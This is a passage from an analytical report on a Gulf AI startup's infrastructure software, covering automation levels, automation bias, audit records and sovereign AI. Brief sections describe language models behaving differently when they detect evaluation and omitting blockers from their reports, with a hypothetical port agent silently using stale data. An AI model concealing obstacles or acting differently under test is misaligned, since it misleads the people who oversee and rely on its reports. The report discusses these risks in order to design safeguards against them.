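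### When the data are missing or wrong

Much of the published research assumes good data. Liu and colleagues combined live data, a simulated port and a genetic algorithm in a study of Tianjin Port in China. They reported 16.5% more throughput and 11.7% less time in port per ship. But their model assumes that all ships and port equipment exchange data in real time and that the status of every pilot and tug is available digitally. Few of 1001's prospective customers are likely to meet those conditions.

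Abu-Ghazaleh told Asharq Al-Awsat that decades-old systems will never supply perfectly clean data and do not need to. 1001 relies instead on data lineage, a record of where each piece of information came from. If data are missing or two sources disagree, he said, the software should show this to the staff and pass the decision to a person.

In the invented example, outdated data can lead the software to recommend the wrong move. Suppose the yard system lists 40 of B's containers beside berth 1, and moving them counts as one hour of waiting. Moving B then totals three hours, two of waiting and one for the containers, against six if it stays, so the software recommends the move. But the yard system stopped updating that morning, and 200 containers are actually there. Moving them counts as five hours, which brings the total to seven, so the port would have done better to leave B where it was.

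Suppose the error runs the other way. The system lists 200 containers, but trucks have already taken 160 of them to berth 2. The software leaves B at berth 1, which loses six hours, when moving it would have lost three. This mistake wastes three times as much time as the other one, and it is harder to notice because the ship waits for the berth it was already assigned.

A third possibility is that the yard beside berth 2 is full although the records show space. B ties up at 16:00, but there is nowhere to put its containers, so the chosen plan cannot go ahead even if it costs less than the alternatives. The airport plans that left aircraft without gates failed in the same way.

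The software might explain its recommendation as "Move B, because only 40 containers need hauling." The reasoning is sound, but the number is false. The planner could catch the error if the software also showed that the number came from the yard system and was five hours old. A useful record of lineage therefore has to include times as well as sources.

A conflict between sources matters when it could change the decision. In the example, every 40 containers count as one hour, so the decision changes at 160 containers. If one system lists 40 and another 120, B should move in either case. If they list 40 and 200, the choice of berth depends on which is right, and somebody should go and check. Software can test for this by solving the problem once with each value, but Abu-Ghazaleh has not said whether 1001 does so. If the software passed every conflict to a person, staff at a large port with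 old systems might get more questions than they could answer and end up approving plans without reading them.

Some conflicts come from inconsistent names. The maintenance system may list a broken crane as QC-04, while the planning system calls the same machine Crane 4. If the software does not match them, its model contains two cranes, and it will assign work to the one recorded as healthy. MEED's *The GCC's AI race starts at handover* (2026) says that consistent asset identities and well-governed data now determine how well new transport projects in the Gulf perform from their first day. Abu-Ghazaleh sees new airports and ports as a chance to build AI in from the design stage. That advantage depends partly on whether contractors hand over records with consistent names.

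When data is missing, the software can sometimes make a cautious assumption and carry on. Umang and colleagues did this for ships that were overdue and had sent no new estimate. They assumed that a ship was equally likely to arrive at any moment between the present time, t, and the latest possible time, A + V, where A is the original estimated arrival time and V is the maximum delay in hours. They planned for an arrival at t + 0.95 × (A + V − t), which leaves a 5% chance that the ship comes later.

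Suppose Ship B is due at 14:00 but could be up to five hours late, and at 15:00 there is still no word from it. The latest possible arrival is 19:00, so the formula gives an arrival time of 18:48. B would then wait 72 minutes for berth 1 and not at all for berth 2. Moving B to berth 2 would save only those 72 minutes, so containers that were worth hauling at 14:00 may no longer be. If B then appears at 15:30, the software has to plan again, and the trucks may have lost 30 minutes they could have spent moving containers.

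## When the system recommends and when it acts

In the example of the late ship, someone at the port reads the software's plan and decides whether to follow it. 1001 has described that person's role in different ways. In the October 2025 press release that Wamda reproduced, the company promised to manage vehicles and resources "with minimal human intervention". The following month Wendel described software that would make "automatic decisions". In the June 2026 release on Wamda, 1001 wrote of "recommending or executing the best action". Nine days later Abu-Ghazaleh told Asharq Al-Awsat that the final decision stays with people, and that the software should earn more autonomy "one decision at a time".

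These statements are compatible if 1001 means to begin with advice and automate each kind of decision once the software has proved reliable. But in June Abu-Ghazaleh said that Gulf business leaders want systems that "make thousands of real-time decisions they can trust". If a port's software made 3,000 decisions a day and a person needed two minutes to check each one, the checking would take 100 hours, which is the full working day of 12 or 13 people. At that volume, either the software makes most decisions alone or the staff approve most of them without checking them properly. A customer would need to know which decisions a person will actually examine.

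### Ten levels of automation

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use a scale to describe how much a system does on its own. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised it in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out the version most people now use. The table applies that version to Ship B, which has to wait for a berth because Ship A is late.

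| Level | What the computer does | Ship B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The planner works out where B should go |
| 2 | Lists every option | The screen shows all the free berths |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows the two best plans |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The software recommends berth 2, and staff make the bookings |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | The planner clicks "approve", and the software books the berth and trucks |
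| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless a person objects in time | The software makes the bookings after ten minutes if nobody stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | The planner gets a message that B has moved |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person who asks | The planner has to look up the change |
| 9 | Acts, and informs a person if it decides to | The planner may or may not hear about it |
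| 10 | Acts without involving anyone | The planner has no part in the decision |

Abu-Ghazaleh's description in July fits level 4 or 5. "Recommending or executing" could mean level 4 or anything above it, and "minimal human intervention" suggests level 6 or higher. The difference between levels 5 and 6 is easy to miss because the screen might look almost the same. If the planner is on the phone and doesn't respond, a level 6 system gives the ship a new berth anyway, while a level 5 system does nothing.

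Parasuraman and colleagues also divided a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A planner who has the final say over B's berth may still depend entirely on the software to know where the containers are and when A will leave. So a promise that people make the final decision doesn't limit how much of the earlier stages is automated.

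*Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments. With more automation, people did better on routine work and had less to do, but they coped worse when the automation failed. This harm was most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. Abu-Ghazaleh drew a similar line when he told Asharq Al-Awsat that a person can catch an analytical tool's mistake before it does harm, whereas software that makes recommendations has become part of the operation. On this evidence, the risk rises at level 4, well before the software carries out any action itself.

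### Fuel trucks, berths and power grids

The right level depends on how soon someone must decide, whether they can undo the decision, and who suffers if it is wrong. Two of the cases below come from Abu-Ghazaleh. The third is a power grid, since 1001 lists energy among its sectors. The levels are this report's judgment, and 1001 has not published its own.

| Decision | Time available | Can staff undo it? | Who suffers from a mistake | Reasonable level |
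|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reroute an airport fuel truck | Minutes | Yes, until the truck is busy with another aircraft | The airline and its passengers | 6 or 7 |
| Give a ship another berth | Usually hours | Easily before the ship ties up, slowly afterwards | Shipping lines, truck companies and cargo owners | 5 |
| Change the load on a power grid | Hours for planned changes, seconds in an emergency | They can restore power, but not everything that its loss damaged | Anyone who loses electricity | 4 or 5 for planned changes |

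Dispatching fuel trucks is the best candidate for automatic action. The software would choose which truck goes to which aircraft and by what route, while the flight crew would still decide how much fuel to take. Most mistakes would only cause a delay, but a truck that crosses a closed taxiway can do real damage, so the airport would have to limit the software to approved routes.

Letting the system reassign a berth without the planner's check gains little. If a port has four hours' warning that a ship will be late, a five-minute check uses about 2% of that time. A mistake can also be worse than a delay, because a loaded ship may sit too deep in the water for the new berth, or its cargo may be too dangerous to unload there.

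Grid staff can reduce demand for electricity by asking large users to cut back or, in an emergency, by disconnecting whole districts. Nobody can approve an action that has to happen within a second, so grids have for decades used protective relays, which disconnect customers automatically when the grid's frequency falls too low. Relays follow simple rules that engineers can test thoroughly, so the need for speed is a poor reason to replace them with AI. Software like 1001's would be more useful hours earlier, for example in moving a desalination plant's pumping to a time when demand is lower. A person can review such a plan, which is worth doing because a mistake could cut off a patient's breathing machine at home or let the metal in an aluminium smelter solidify.

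In each case, a human check saves roughly p × c × H on average, where p is the chance that a recommendation is wrong, c is the chance that the person notices the mistake, and H is the cost of the mistake. If the software is wrong once in 100 times and the person notices half of those mistakes, the check saves an average of 0.5% of H per recommendation.

- For the fuel truck, Abu-Ghazaleh told Wendel that delay at Dubai's airport costs $100 a minute. At that rate a 15-minute delay costs $1,500, and the check is worth $7.50. That may justify a glance from a dispatcher, but not holding the aircraft for even one extra minute.
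- For the berth, four needless hours cost about $16,000, and the check is worth $80, far more than five minutes of a planner's time.
- For the grid, if a mistake costs $10 million, the check is worth $50,000.

The result depends heavily on c. If the dispatcher notices only one mistake in ten, the check on the fuel truck is worth $1.50.

### How often people follow bad advice

Experiments suggest that people do well to notice half of an automated system's mistakes. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students fly a simulated aircraft. All of them had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, the students using it missed the problem 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those without an aid. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted,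 the students did it anyway 65% of the time.

Experienced port planners differ from students in a simulator, but expertise only partly protects against automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
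|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The radiologists had the image in front of them, so they could have seen that the suggestion was wrong. A port planner often has less information at hand, because the evidence against a plan may be in the yard or in another department's system.

Effects in ordinary use may be smaller. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed research on computer advice, mostly in medicine, and pooled the comparable studies. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. Correct advice also prevents mistakes, so people who sometimes follow bad advice may still do better with the software than without it. The experiments undermine the narrower claim that the software is safe because a person approves its plans.

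People also miss problems when software stops warning them. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, failed shortly after two in the afternoon. The control-room staff did not realise this for more than an hour, and took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was in order while power lines were failing. By that evening about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power, according to the final report of the joint American and Canadian task force (2004). FirstEnergy's software was at the bottom of the scale, with no authority to act, but its failure still contributed to the blackout.

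### How long it takes to prove reliability

Abu-Ghazaleh said such software can be trusted in critical infrastructure only if it is consistently reliable, can explain every recommendation or action, and records each step so that people can audit and reverse it. "Failure in these environments is not a software bug in a report," he told Asharq Al-Awsat. "It is a crisis." He did not say how reliable the software has to be or how a customer would measure its reliability.

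To be 95% confident that the software makes serious mistakes less than once in 1,000 decisions, an operator needs about 3,000 decisions in a row without one. If the probability of a serious mistake in each decision is p, the chance of n decisions in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p.

An airport that assigns 600 fuel trucks a day would reach 3,000 decisions in five days. A port that moves ten ships a day to new berths would need 300 days, and a grid with 20 emergencies a year would need 150 years. Using a record of real decisions to justify autonomy is therefore practical for frequent, minor decisions, but for rare and dangerous ones the evidence would have to come from simulations.

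The calculation also assumes that future conditions will resemble those in the trial, which is doubtful in the Gulf of 2026. In the simulations of a busy Saqr Port, the optimiser lost most of its advantage over existing practice once arrivals became very uncertain. Software cleared to act on its own after a trial on calm days would need to be tested again before doing so during disruption. It would also need new tests after a major update, since the earlier record belongs to a different version.

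A language model that can recognise a test may behave differently in real work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated. An operator can reduce this problem by running the software on live data for some months without letting it act, then comparing its recommendations with what the staff did and how it turned out.

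### What an explanation can leave out

Airports also want Abu-Ghazaleh's second condition. Kundu, of the American airport authority MWAA, wants staff to see "not just the outcome but the 'why'" (Future Travel Experience, 2025). But an explanation can make over-reliance worse. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that people accepted an AI's recommendations more often when they saw its explanations, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. An explanation makes a plan sound carefully considered, and a reader with little time may treat that as evidence that the plan is right.

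*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make people engage with a problem before relying on an AI, such as asking for their decision before showing the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, though participants liked the most effective ones least. A port could use the method for its most serious decisions, but the software would save planners no time if they had to do this thousands of times a day.

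The explanation also has to be true. With a solver, part of it is easy to check, because the software can calculate the best plan that keeps Ship B at berth 1 and compare it with the plan that moves B. The difference is a fact about the solver's model, and anyone can recompute it. An explanation written by a language model is less certain, because the language model may leave out something that happened while it was working.

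In November 2026, OpenAI announced two models in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

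A similar omission could happen at a port. An AI agent might try to read the latest yard records, find the file missing and use yesterday's instead. The solver would produce a sound plan from the old numbers, and the agent would explain it clearly without mentioning the missing file. Like the control-room staff in Ohio, the planner would see nothing wrong. Abu-Ghazaleh has promised that the software will show staff gaps in the data, but it can do that only if the part that reports them works.

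OpenAI did not test its models in ports, and 1001 has not said which models it uses. Still, the results are a good reason not to rely solely on a language model's account of its own work. An ordinary program can record which files the agent opened, which attempts failed and how old the data were, and show this record beside the model's explanation. The model's written reasoning cannot fully replace such a record. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less likely than an earlier one to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

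### What an audit record can do

An audit record differs from an explanation in that it lets people reconstruct a decision after something has gone wrong. For Ship B, it would contain the recommendation, the data and their age, the rejected alternatives, and who approved the plan and when. Abu-Ghazaleh also wants such records to make decisions reversible. That works for a booking, but once B has tied up at the wrong berth, someone has to order tugs to move it, and the record can only help the port find out why it happened.

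Records can also show whether human oversight is working. If planners approve 99% of recommendations in under five seconds each, they probably aren't checking them. A high approval rate alone proves little, since the software may be good. To test whether planners are checking, a port could occasionally show them a deliberately bad recommendation and withdraw it before anything moves. Airports already test security screeners this way, by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray scans of harmless bags. The share of planted mistakes that planners catch would directly measure c.

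The record also affects who takes the blame. An expert interviewed in International Airport Review's *How agentic AI will reshape airport operations* recommended that airports agree in advance "who approves, who executes, and who is liable". Without such an agreement, blame tends to fall on the person whose name is in the record. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, used that phrase for people blamed for failures in automated systems they barely controlled. A planner with a few seconds for each approval would be in that position.

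### Official guidance and Gulf rules

The most relevant official guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia, Britain and several other countries. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as cranes, pumps and circuit breakers. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a task needs it, assign responsibility for it, and build in human oversight and a way to keep working if the AI fails. They also advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. The guidance isn't binding, and no Gulf government helped publish it.

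Under this advice, moving from recommending to executing is also a security decision. Software that only recommends can work with a one-way connection that sends data out of the control system and lets nothing back in. Software that acts needs a path in, which an attacker might also use. Lee (2026) warned in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that state-backed attackers are already studying how industrial control systems work, and that security monitoring there is falling behind the adoption of AI. Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells such monitoring, but the point about the connection doesn't depend on Lee's warning. The fuel truck is again the easier case, because the software could send a message to the driver's tablet without connecting to a control system.

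Gulf governments have binding rules on cybersecurity and mostly voluntary principles on AI. Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority issued mandatory controls for operational technology in 2022. They include rules on separating networks, restricting remote access, managing changes and keeping logs, all of which would affect how 1001 connects to a port. The Saudi Data and AI Authority's voluntary ethics principles of 2023 call for reliability, transparency and accountability, much like Abu-Ghazaleh's three conditions. The UAE's AI charter of 2024 includes human oversight among its principles, and Qatar's National Cyber Security Agency published guidelines on the secure use of AI the same year.

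None of these documents specifies which decisions at a port or airport need a person's approval. The European Union's AI Act, which does not govern Gulf ports, requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output. In Saudi Arabia, the debate was still open in the autumn of 2026. Hussain (2026), in *Saudi Arabia's AI ambitions put human oversight in focus*, asked how much decision-making authority machines should have in transport and logistics. A month later, Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents set to reshape Saudi business operations, experts say*, described Saudi companies as moving from AI that advises to agents that carry out tasks, with data quality and governance still a problem.

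For now, much depends on the contract between 1001 and each customer. It could list every type of decision with its level, the evidence needed to raise that level, and the events that lower it, such as a storm, a software update or a run of bad recommendations. It should also specify who may lower the level. A night-shift dispatcher, for example, should be able to return the fuel trucks to level 4 without calling 1001 first.

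## What makes an AI system sovereign

A contract between 1001 and a port can settle who approves a new berth for Ship B. Control of the software that proposes the berth is harder to settle, because it may be split among several companies and governments. In the June 2026 release on Wamda, 1001 says its systems are "built, owned and governed locally". But researchers and companies define "sovereign" in several ways, and 1001's systems could meet only some of those definitions.

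### Sovereign AI, data localisation and sovereign cloud

*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi et al., 2026) defines sovereign AI as the capability to govern strategically important AI systems in line with national law and the public interest, with enough practical autonomy over data, computing, model adaptation and safety controls. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, puts more weight on production. It defines sovereign AI as a nation's capability to produce AI with "its own infrastructure, data, workforce, and business networks" (quoted in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey et al., 2026). A country can meet this definition even if its infrastructure runs entirely on chips bought from Nvidia.

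Data localisation, which means keeping data inside the country, is one of two narrower ideas often mistaken for sovereign AI. If a Saudi port stores a ship's cargo records on a server in Jeddah, it has localised them, even if an American company runs the server and its staff in Seattle can read the files. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) stresses that storing data locally does not stop foreign companies from managing it.

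A sovereign cloud adds control over access. Saudi staff might hold the encryption keys, for example, so that the cloud provider's staff in Seattle couldn't read the records. But the planning software on that cloud could still send every question to a model in California. If the model's owner closed the account, the planning software would stop working, even though the records would still be safe. Sovereign AI therefore also requires control over the model and its updates, and the ability to keep it running.

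### The four pillars

Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consulting firm Accenture, divide sovereign AI into four pillars:

- Data, meaning the ownership and care of the information that trains and feeds the system. At a port, this includes ship schedules, cargo records and the staff knowledge that 1001's agents collect.
- Compute, meaning chips, servers and cloud services.
- Models, meaning control over the general-purpose models underneath, such as a language model that turns a planner's message into a constraint.
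- Norms, meaning local languages, values and priorities. A port's norms include its view on whether a punctual ship should wait because another one came late.

Each country gets a score from 0 to 1 on each pillar. Its overall score is the weighted sum S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N, where the weights add up to 1. Spending on a pillar raises its score quickly at first and more slowly later. The model score also gets a bonus of θ × D × C, where θ measures how much data and compute reinforce each other. The bonus is zero if either data or compute is zero, since a country needs both to adapt a model.

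A weighted sum suits a finance ministry dividing a budget better than it suits 1001's customers. With equal weights, a country with perfect scores for data, models and norms but zero for compute would score 0.75, even though it could not run any AI. If customers fear that someone will switch the system off, the lowest score matters more than the average.

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a rival list by Cellucci and Singh that replaces norms with "interaction", meaning that users' questions and the model's answers stay within the country's data boundaries. This matters for 1001 because a planner who tells an AI agent which crane fails in the heat is also describing the port's weak points.

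### Legal and operational sovereignty

A country can hold every legal right over a system and still be unable to run it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) therefore separates legal sovereignty (jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership) from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to observe a system, make decisions, check them and carry them out.

A port can have full legal sovereignty over an AI system but very little operational sovereignty. Suppose it owns its servers and a permanent licence for the software, but only an engineer at 1001 can read the logs and restart the software when it stops replanning. Another port rents foreign software, but its staff have a tested copy, the passwords and enough training to change a constraint. This port has more operational control, and could keep berthing ships even on the night it lost a lawsuit against the supplier.

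Operational sovereignty can also shrink after the purchase. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, lists what an essential service may have to do to leave a cloud provider: rewrite its applications, move large datasets, replace its identity and monitoring services, rebuild its customised models and retrain staff. Tran calls the practical alternatives that remain after a commitment "retained option value". For a customer of 1001, these alternatives would depend largely on whether it could export the live operational model in a form that a competitor could use. If it could not, replacing even one application might take about 16 weeks, the time 1001 needs for a first one.

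Legal control is often divided too. One government can claim jurisdiction over a data centre because it is in that government's territory, and another because the company that runs it is based in its country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimates how common this is from 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies ran 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total value. That 48% rises to 75% if the projects with no identified operator, which made up 36% of the total value, are left out. Among projects meant for AI, the American share was 56% of the value. The data end in 2024, before the Gulf announced its largest AI campuses.

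### "Built, owned and governed locally", layer by layer

1001 did not specify in the release whether the customer, 1001 itself or a local partner owns the systems. It also did not define "local", which means different things for different layers of the system.

| Layer | What "local" could mean | What is known | What 1001 has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Made in the Gulf, or only installed there | American firms design most advanced AI chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them | Which chips the software needs and who owns them |
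| Data centre | On the customer's site, or elsewhere in the country | Nothing specific to 1001 | The location and the operator |
| Model | Trained in the Gulf, or downloaded and run there | The founder does not expect the region necessarily to compete in frontier models | Which models the software uses and where they run |
| Application | Written in the Gulf, or owned by the customer | 1001 develops it and has advertised technical jobs in Dubai, Doha and London | Who owns the code and whether customers get a copy |
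| Engineers | Resident in the customer's country | They work on the customer's site at first | How many live in each country and who takes over when they leave |
| Supplier | A Gulf company, or one with Gulf shareholders | Five of the six named funds are American, and one belongs to the Saudi state | Place of incorporation, shareholdings and board seats |

Chips may matter less to 1001 than to the region's governments. A solver that replans berths or gates can run on ordinary processors, and Jiang and colleagues ran their airport method on a laptop. Language models usually need AI chips, but a small one can run on a single server. A port could buy that server in advance and keep a spare.

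The model is a bigger problem for the claim that the system is built locally. Abu-Ghazaleh told Semafor that the region would not necessarily compete in frontier models. That seems at odds with the release, where Shakir of Lux praised the team for proving that "frontier AI for critical infrastructure" can be built locally. Both can be right if Shakir meant the finished application, since a company can build an advanced berth planner on somebody else's model, but in that case only the application is local.

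1001 has three ways to get a model. It can pay for access to a foreign frontier model, but the owner can withdraw that access. It can download an open-weight model, which it can keep running whatever the developer does, though improved versions will come from abroad. Or it can use a model from the Gulf, such as the UAE's Falcon or Saudi Arabia's ALLaM. A model well behind the frontier may be good enough to interpret a message about a broken crane, so Abu-Ghazaleh's modest view of the region's prospects doesn't necessarily rule out a sovereign product.

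It is also unclear where 1001's programmers work. One of the company's job adverts let the engineer work in Doha or London, so some of the code may be written in Britain. The Series A release mentions recruits from Yale, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon but not the share of staff who come from or live in the Gulf.

### The company's argument and its weak points

In the release, 1001 described its "bigger bet" as the idea that a country's sovereignty over the next decade will rest on its ability to develop, run and control the AI in its most important sectors. The company has not set out its reasoning step by step, but it seems to be this:

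1. Critical infrastructure will come to depend on AI.
2. Whoever controls that AI can withhold it.
3. Local building, ownership and governance take this power away from outsiders.
4. So a country that wants to remain sovereign has to build, own and govern such AI locally.

The port's dependence on 1001's software may be limited at first, because the software sits above systems the port already has. If it stopped, the cranes would still work and the planners could return to their old methods. In simulations of Saqr Port, going back from the optimiser to existing practice would have raised costs by roughly 7% to 22%, which is expensive but much less serious than a shutdown. But after five years of automated planning, a port will have fewer people who can assign berths by hand, and it may have accepted more ships than they could handle. Dependence is therefore likely to grow with use, and to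 grow faster where the software acts without approval.

The second premise is too broad, because some kinds of control give no power to withhold. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall a copy that a port has downloaded. A chipmaker can refuse the next order, but the chips in the server room keep working. Still, some suppliers do cut customers off. Yew and colleagues cite Microsoft, which ended an Israeli military unit's access to a cloud service in 2025. The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) describes a slower version, in which buyers lost future supplies because Washington wanted to keep American technology from reaching China through their region. A provider can shut off a cloud service within minutes, but a chip embargo might not affect a port with working servers for years. A better premise would be that a company running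 the AI remotely can withhold it at once, while suppliers of its parts can do so only eventually.

Local control may also just shift power from a foreign supplier to a Gulf one, which can still go bankrupt, quarrel with a customer or double its price. 1001 could answer that a Saudi court can order a company in Riyadh to keep a service running but has little power over one in California. This is a real advantage, but only if the people and companies involved are within the court's reach. That depends on where 1001's legal entities and engineers are, and the company has disclosed little about either.

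The conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true, because they would show only that local building, ownership and governance are enough to protect a country, not that they are necessary. A port could buy foreign software and insist on the right to run the last version indefinitely, a copy of the source code held by a third party, and a yearly exercise in which its own staff run the system alone. Singh and Sengupta recommend similar safeguards for India, including exit clauses and domestic fallbacks for critical work.

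1001's best reply is that rights on paper are of little use without people who can exercise them, and that building locally trains those people. Shakir made a similar point in the release, describing the aim as "the capability to run its most important systems" as well as AI itself. The reply is persuasive if the skills spread to customers or the wider labour market, but if they stay inside 1001, the port depends on a local supplier it cannot leave.

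### Two hard cases

A port in Jeddah could run 1001's software on its own servers while 1001's engineers maintain it from Dubai. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are separate states with separate courts, though 1001 might call this arrangement local because it describes itself as based in the GCC. Relations between Gulf states can also break down. In June 2017, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain broke off relations with Qatar and closed their airspace and ports to its aircraft and ships, in a dispute that lasted until January 2021. 1001 has been hiring in both Dubai and Doha, so a similar dispute could divide its staff.

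The port meets the data localisation test because its records stay in Jeddah. Whether the system is sovereign depends on what happens if the connection to Dubai fails. If Saudi staff hold the administrator accounts and have practised restarting the software and editing its rules, the port loses only outside technical support. If only the engineers in Dubai can do these things, the port still depends on a foreign operator, even though the server is in Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia's mandatory controls for operational technology already restrict remote access, which gives 1001 a practical reason to put engineers in the kingdom.

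The other case is an airport in Abu Dhabi that hosts the software itself, with a supplier whose shareholders, like 1001's, include American funds and the Saudi state. For this airport, the supplier's place of incorporation matters more than its list of investors. A minority shareholder cannot order an engineer to disable a customer's software, though it can vote, appoint a director if its contract allows, and perhaps block or encourage a sale of the company. American shareholders do not make a company legally American, but if 1001's parent is a Delaware corporation, as many venture-backed startups are, American authorities could give it orders directly, wherever the servers were.

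Sanabil's Saudi stake creates a risk of leaked commercial information more than of a shutdown. A port in Jeddah can treat the investment as evidence of local ownership, but for an airport in Abu Dhabi it means that a neighbouring government owns part of a supplier that knows the airport's bottlenecks. The same government, through the PIF, owns Riyadh Air, a new competitor for the Gulf's transfer passengers. A contract can limit what 1001 tells its shareholders. Still, 1001 cannot be locally owned in all six GCC states unless "local" means the whole bloc, because an investor from one state is foreign in the other five.

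### Sovereignty as a product, and the oil concessions

Yew and colleagues examined Nvidia's blog posts on sovereignty from 2019 to 2025, along with material from large cloud and model companies. They warn that suppliers could define sovereignty, a contested political value, on their own terms. Nvidia, for instance, offers "sovereign AI" to governments and "self-sovereign AI" to companies, and recommends the second partly as a way to handle government scrutiny, so a government and a company in the same country could each use what they buy from Nvidia against the other.

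The researchers compare this with oil in the twentieth-century Middle East, where governments signed concessions giving foreign companies exclusive rights to the oil under large areas of land. The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, which later became BP, used complicated royalty formulas that helped it keep control of the profits and limited what Iran could negotiate. Aramco, then an American company, hired historians and political scientists to present its business as an "Arabian-American Partnership" that was modernising Saudi Arabia. Sanabil's description of 1001 as a potential "key sovereign AI partner" resembles Aramco's language, although here the Saudi side is calling the company a partner.

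The oil-producing countries gained legal sovereignty over their industry before they gained operational sovereignty. In the 1970s new contracts gave them more formal ownership and control, but many lacked the expertise to examine what the companies were doing. Training had mostly taught local workers to operate particular machines, while engineering and research stayed abroad.

Yew and colleagues suggest testing AI suppliers by how much technology they transfer, especially whether people learn skills that work with any supplier's tools. Nvidia's NeMo toolkit, for example, is open source, but using it in production requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip per year. A port with eight chips would pay at least $36,000 a year. Aramco, now Saudi-owned, scores its suppliers on the Saudis they train, the salaries they pay to Saudis and the research they do in the kingdom. A Gulf port could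 score 1001 the same way, and also test whether the port's planners can change a rule without 1001's help.

The comparison fits 1001 especially well for data. Yew and colleagues warn that companies may extract data from a country through the AI services they sell there. Abu-Ghazaleh plans to sell abroad, so what a planner in Jeddah knows about late ships could improve a product for a European port. Oil companies paid a royalty on what they extracted, but 1001 has not said whether its early customers would get a share of foreign sales, or whether their contracts let it reuse what it learns from them.

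In other respects the comparison is weaker. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that oil companies came to buy a resource, whereas AI companies present themselves as bringing one. A port also keeps its crane records after sharing them, while oil is gone once it is shipped. Saudi Arabia's 1933 concession was to run for 60 years, far longer than an ordinary software contract, and Gulf governments have much more money and bargaining power now than they had then. The evidence on AI comes largely from the marketing of companies far bigger than 1001, so it shows more about how those companies sell sovereignty than about what their customers get.

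### Managed interdependence and the Gulf's programmes

Singh and Sengupta are more relaxed about foreign suppliers. No country makes every part of AI by itself, they argue, so a government should choose which dependencies to accept and protect itself against the rest. They call this managed interdependence, and they give a formula for the best level of openness, O, where 0 is isolation and 1 is full openness:

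O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

Here α is the weight a government puts on sovereignty, g and k describe the benefits of openness, and λp is the harm from exposure to foreign pressure. If g = 1, k = 4 and λp = 0.6, a government with α = 0.4 should choose an openness of 0.75, and one with α = 0.7 should choose 0.25. At α = 0.9 the formula gives a negative number, which means complete isolation.

Singh and Sengupta conclude that an intermediate level is best for Saudi Arabia and the UAE. This is sensible, but their formula does not prove it. They estimate none of the numbers for the Gulf, and they say both governments put a high weight on sovereignty, which pushes the answer towards isolation. The formula is more helpful on the value of safeguards. If an agreement with a supplier halves the cost of exposure, the best choice for the government with α = 0.7 rises from 0.25 to 0.75. Their example is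 Microsoft's 2024 deal with the Abu Dhabi-backed AI company G42, which came with an assurance agreement between the American and Emirati governments.

All six GCC states have national AI strategies, according to *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (Soliman, 2026), a primer from the Middle East Institute in Washington. Each combines domestic projects with foreign technology or capital. The table draws on Soliman and on Singh and Sengupta.

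| Country | Domestic projects | Foreign technology or capital |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Humain, a state AI company; the ALLaM Arabic model; a government cloud | Nvidia chips; IBM software |
| UAE | G42; the Falcon and Jais models; a university devoted to AI | Nvidia chips; Microsoft cloud services |
| Qatar | Qai, a state AI company; the Fanar Arabic model | A Google cloud region; Scale AI tools; a $20 billion venture with Brookfield |
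| Kuwait | Private data centres; sovereign wealth in a global AI infrastructure fund | A planned Microsoft cloud region |
| Bahrain | A national policy on the use of AI | An Amazon cloud region, open since 2019 |
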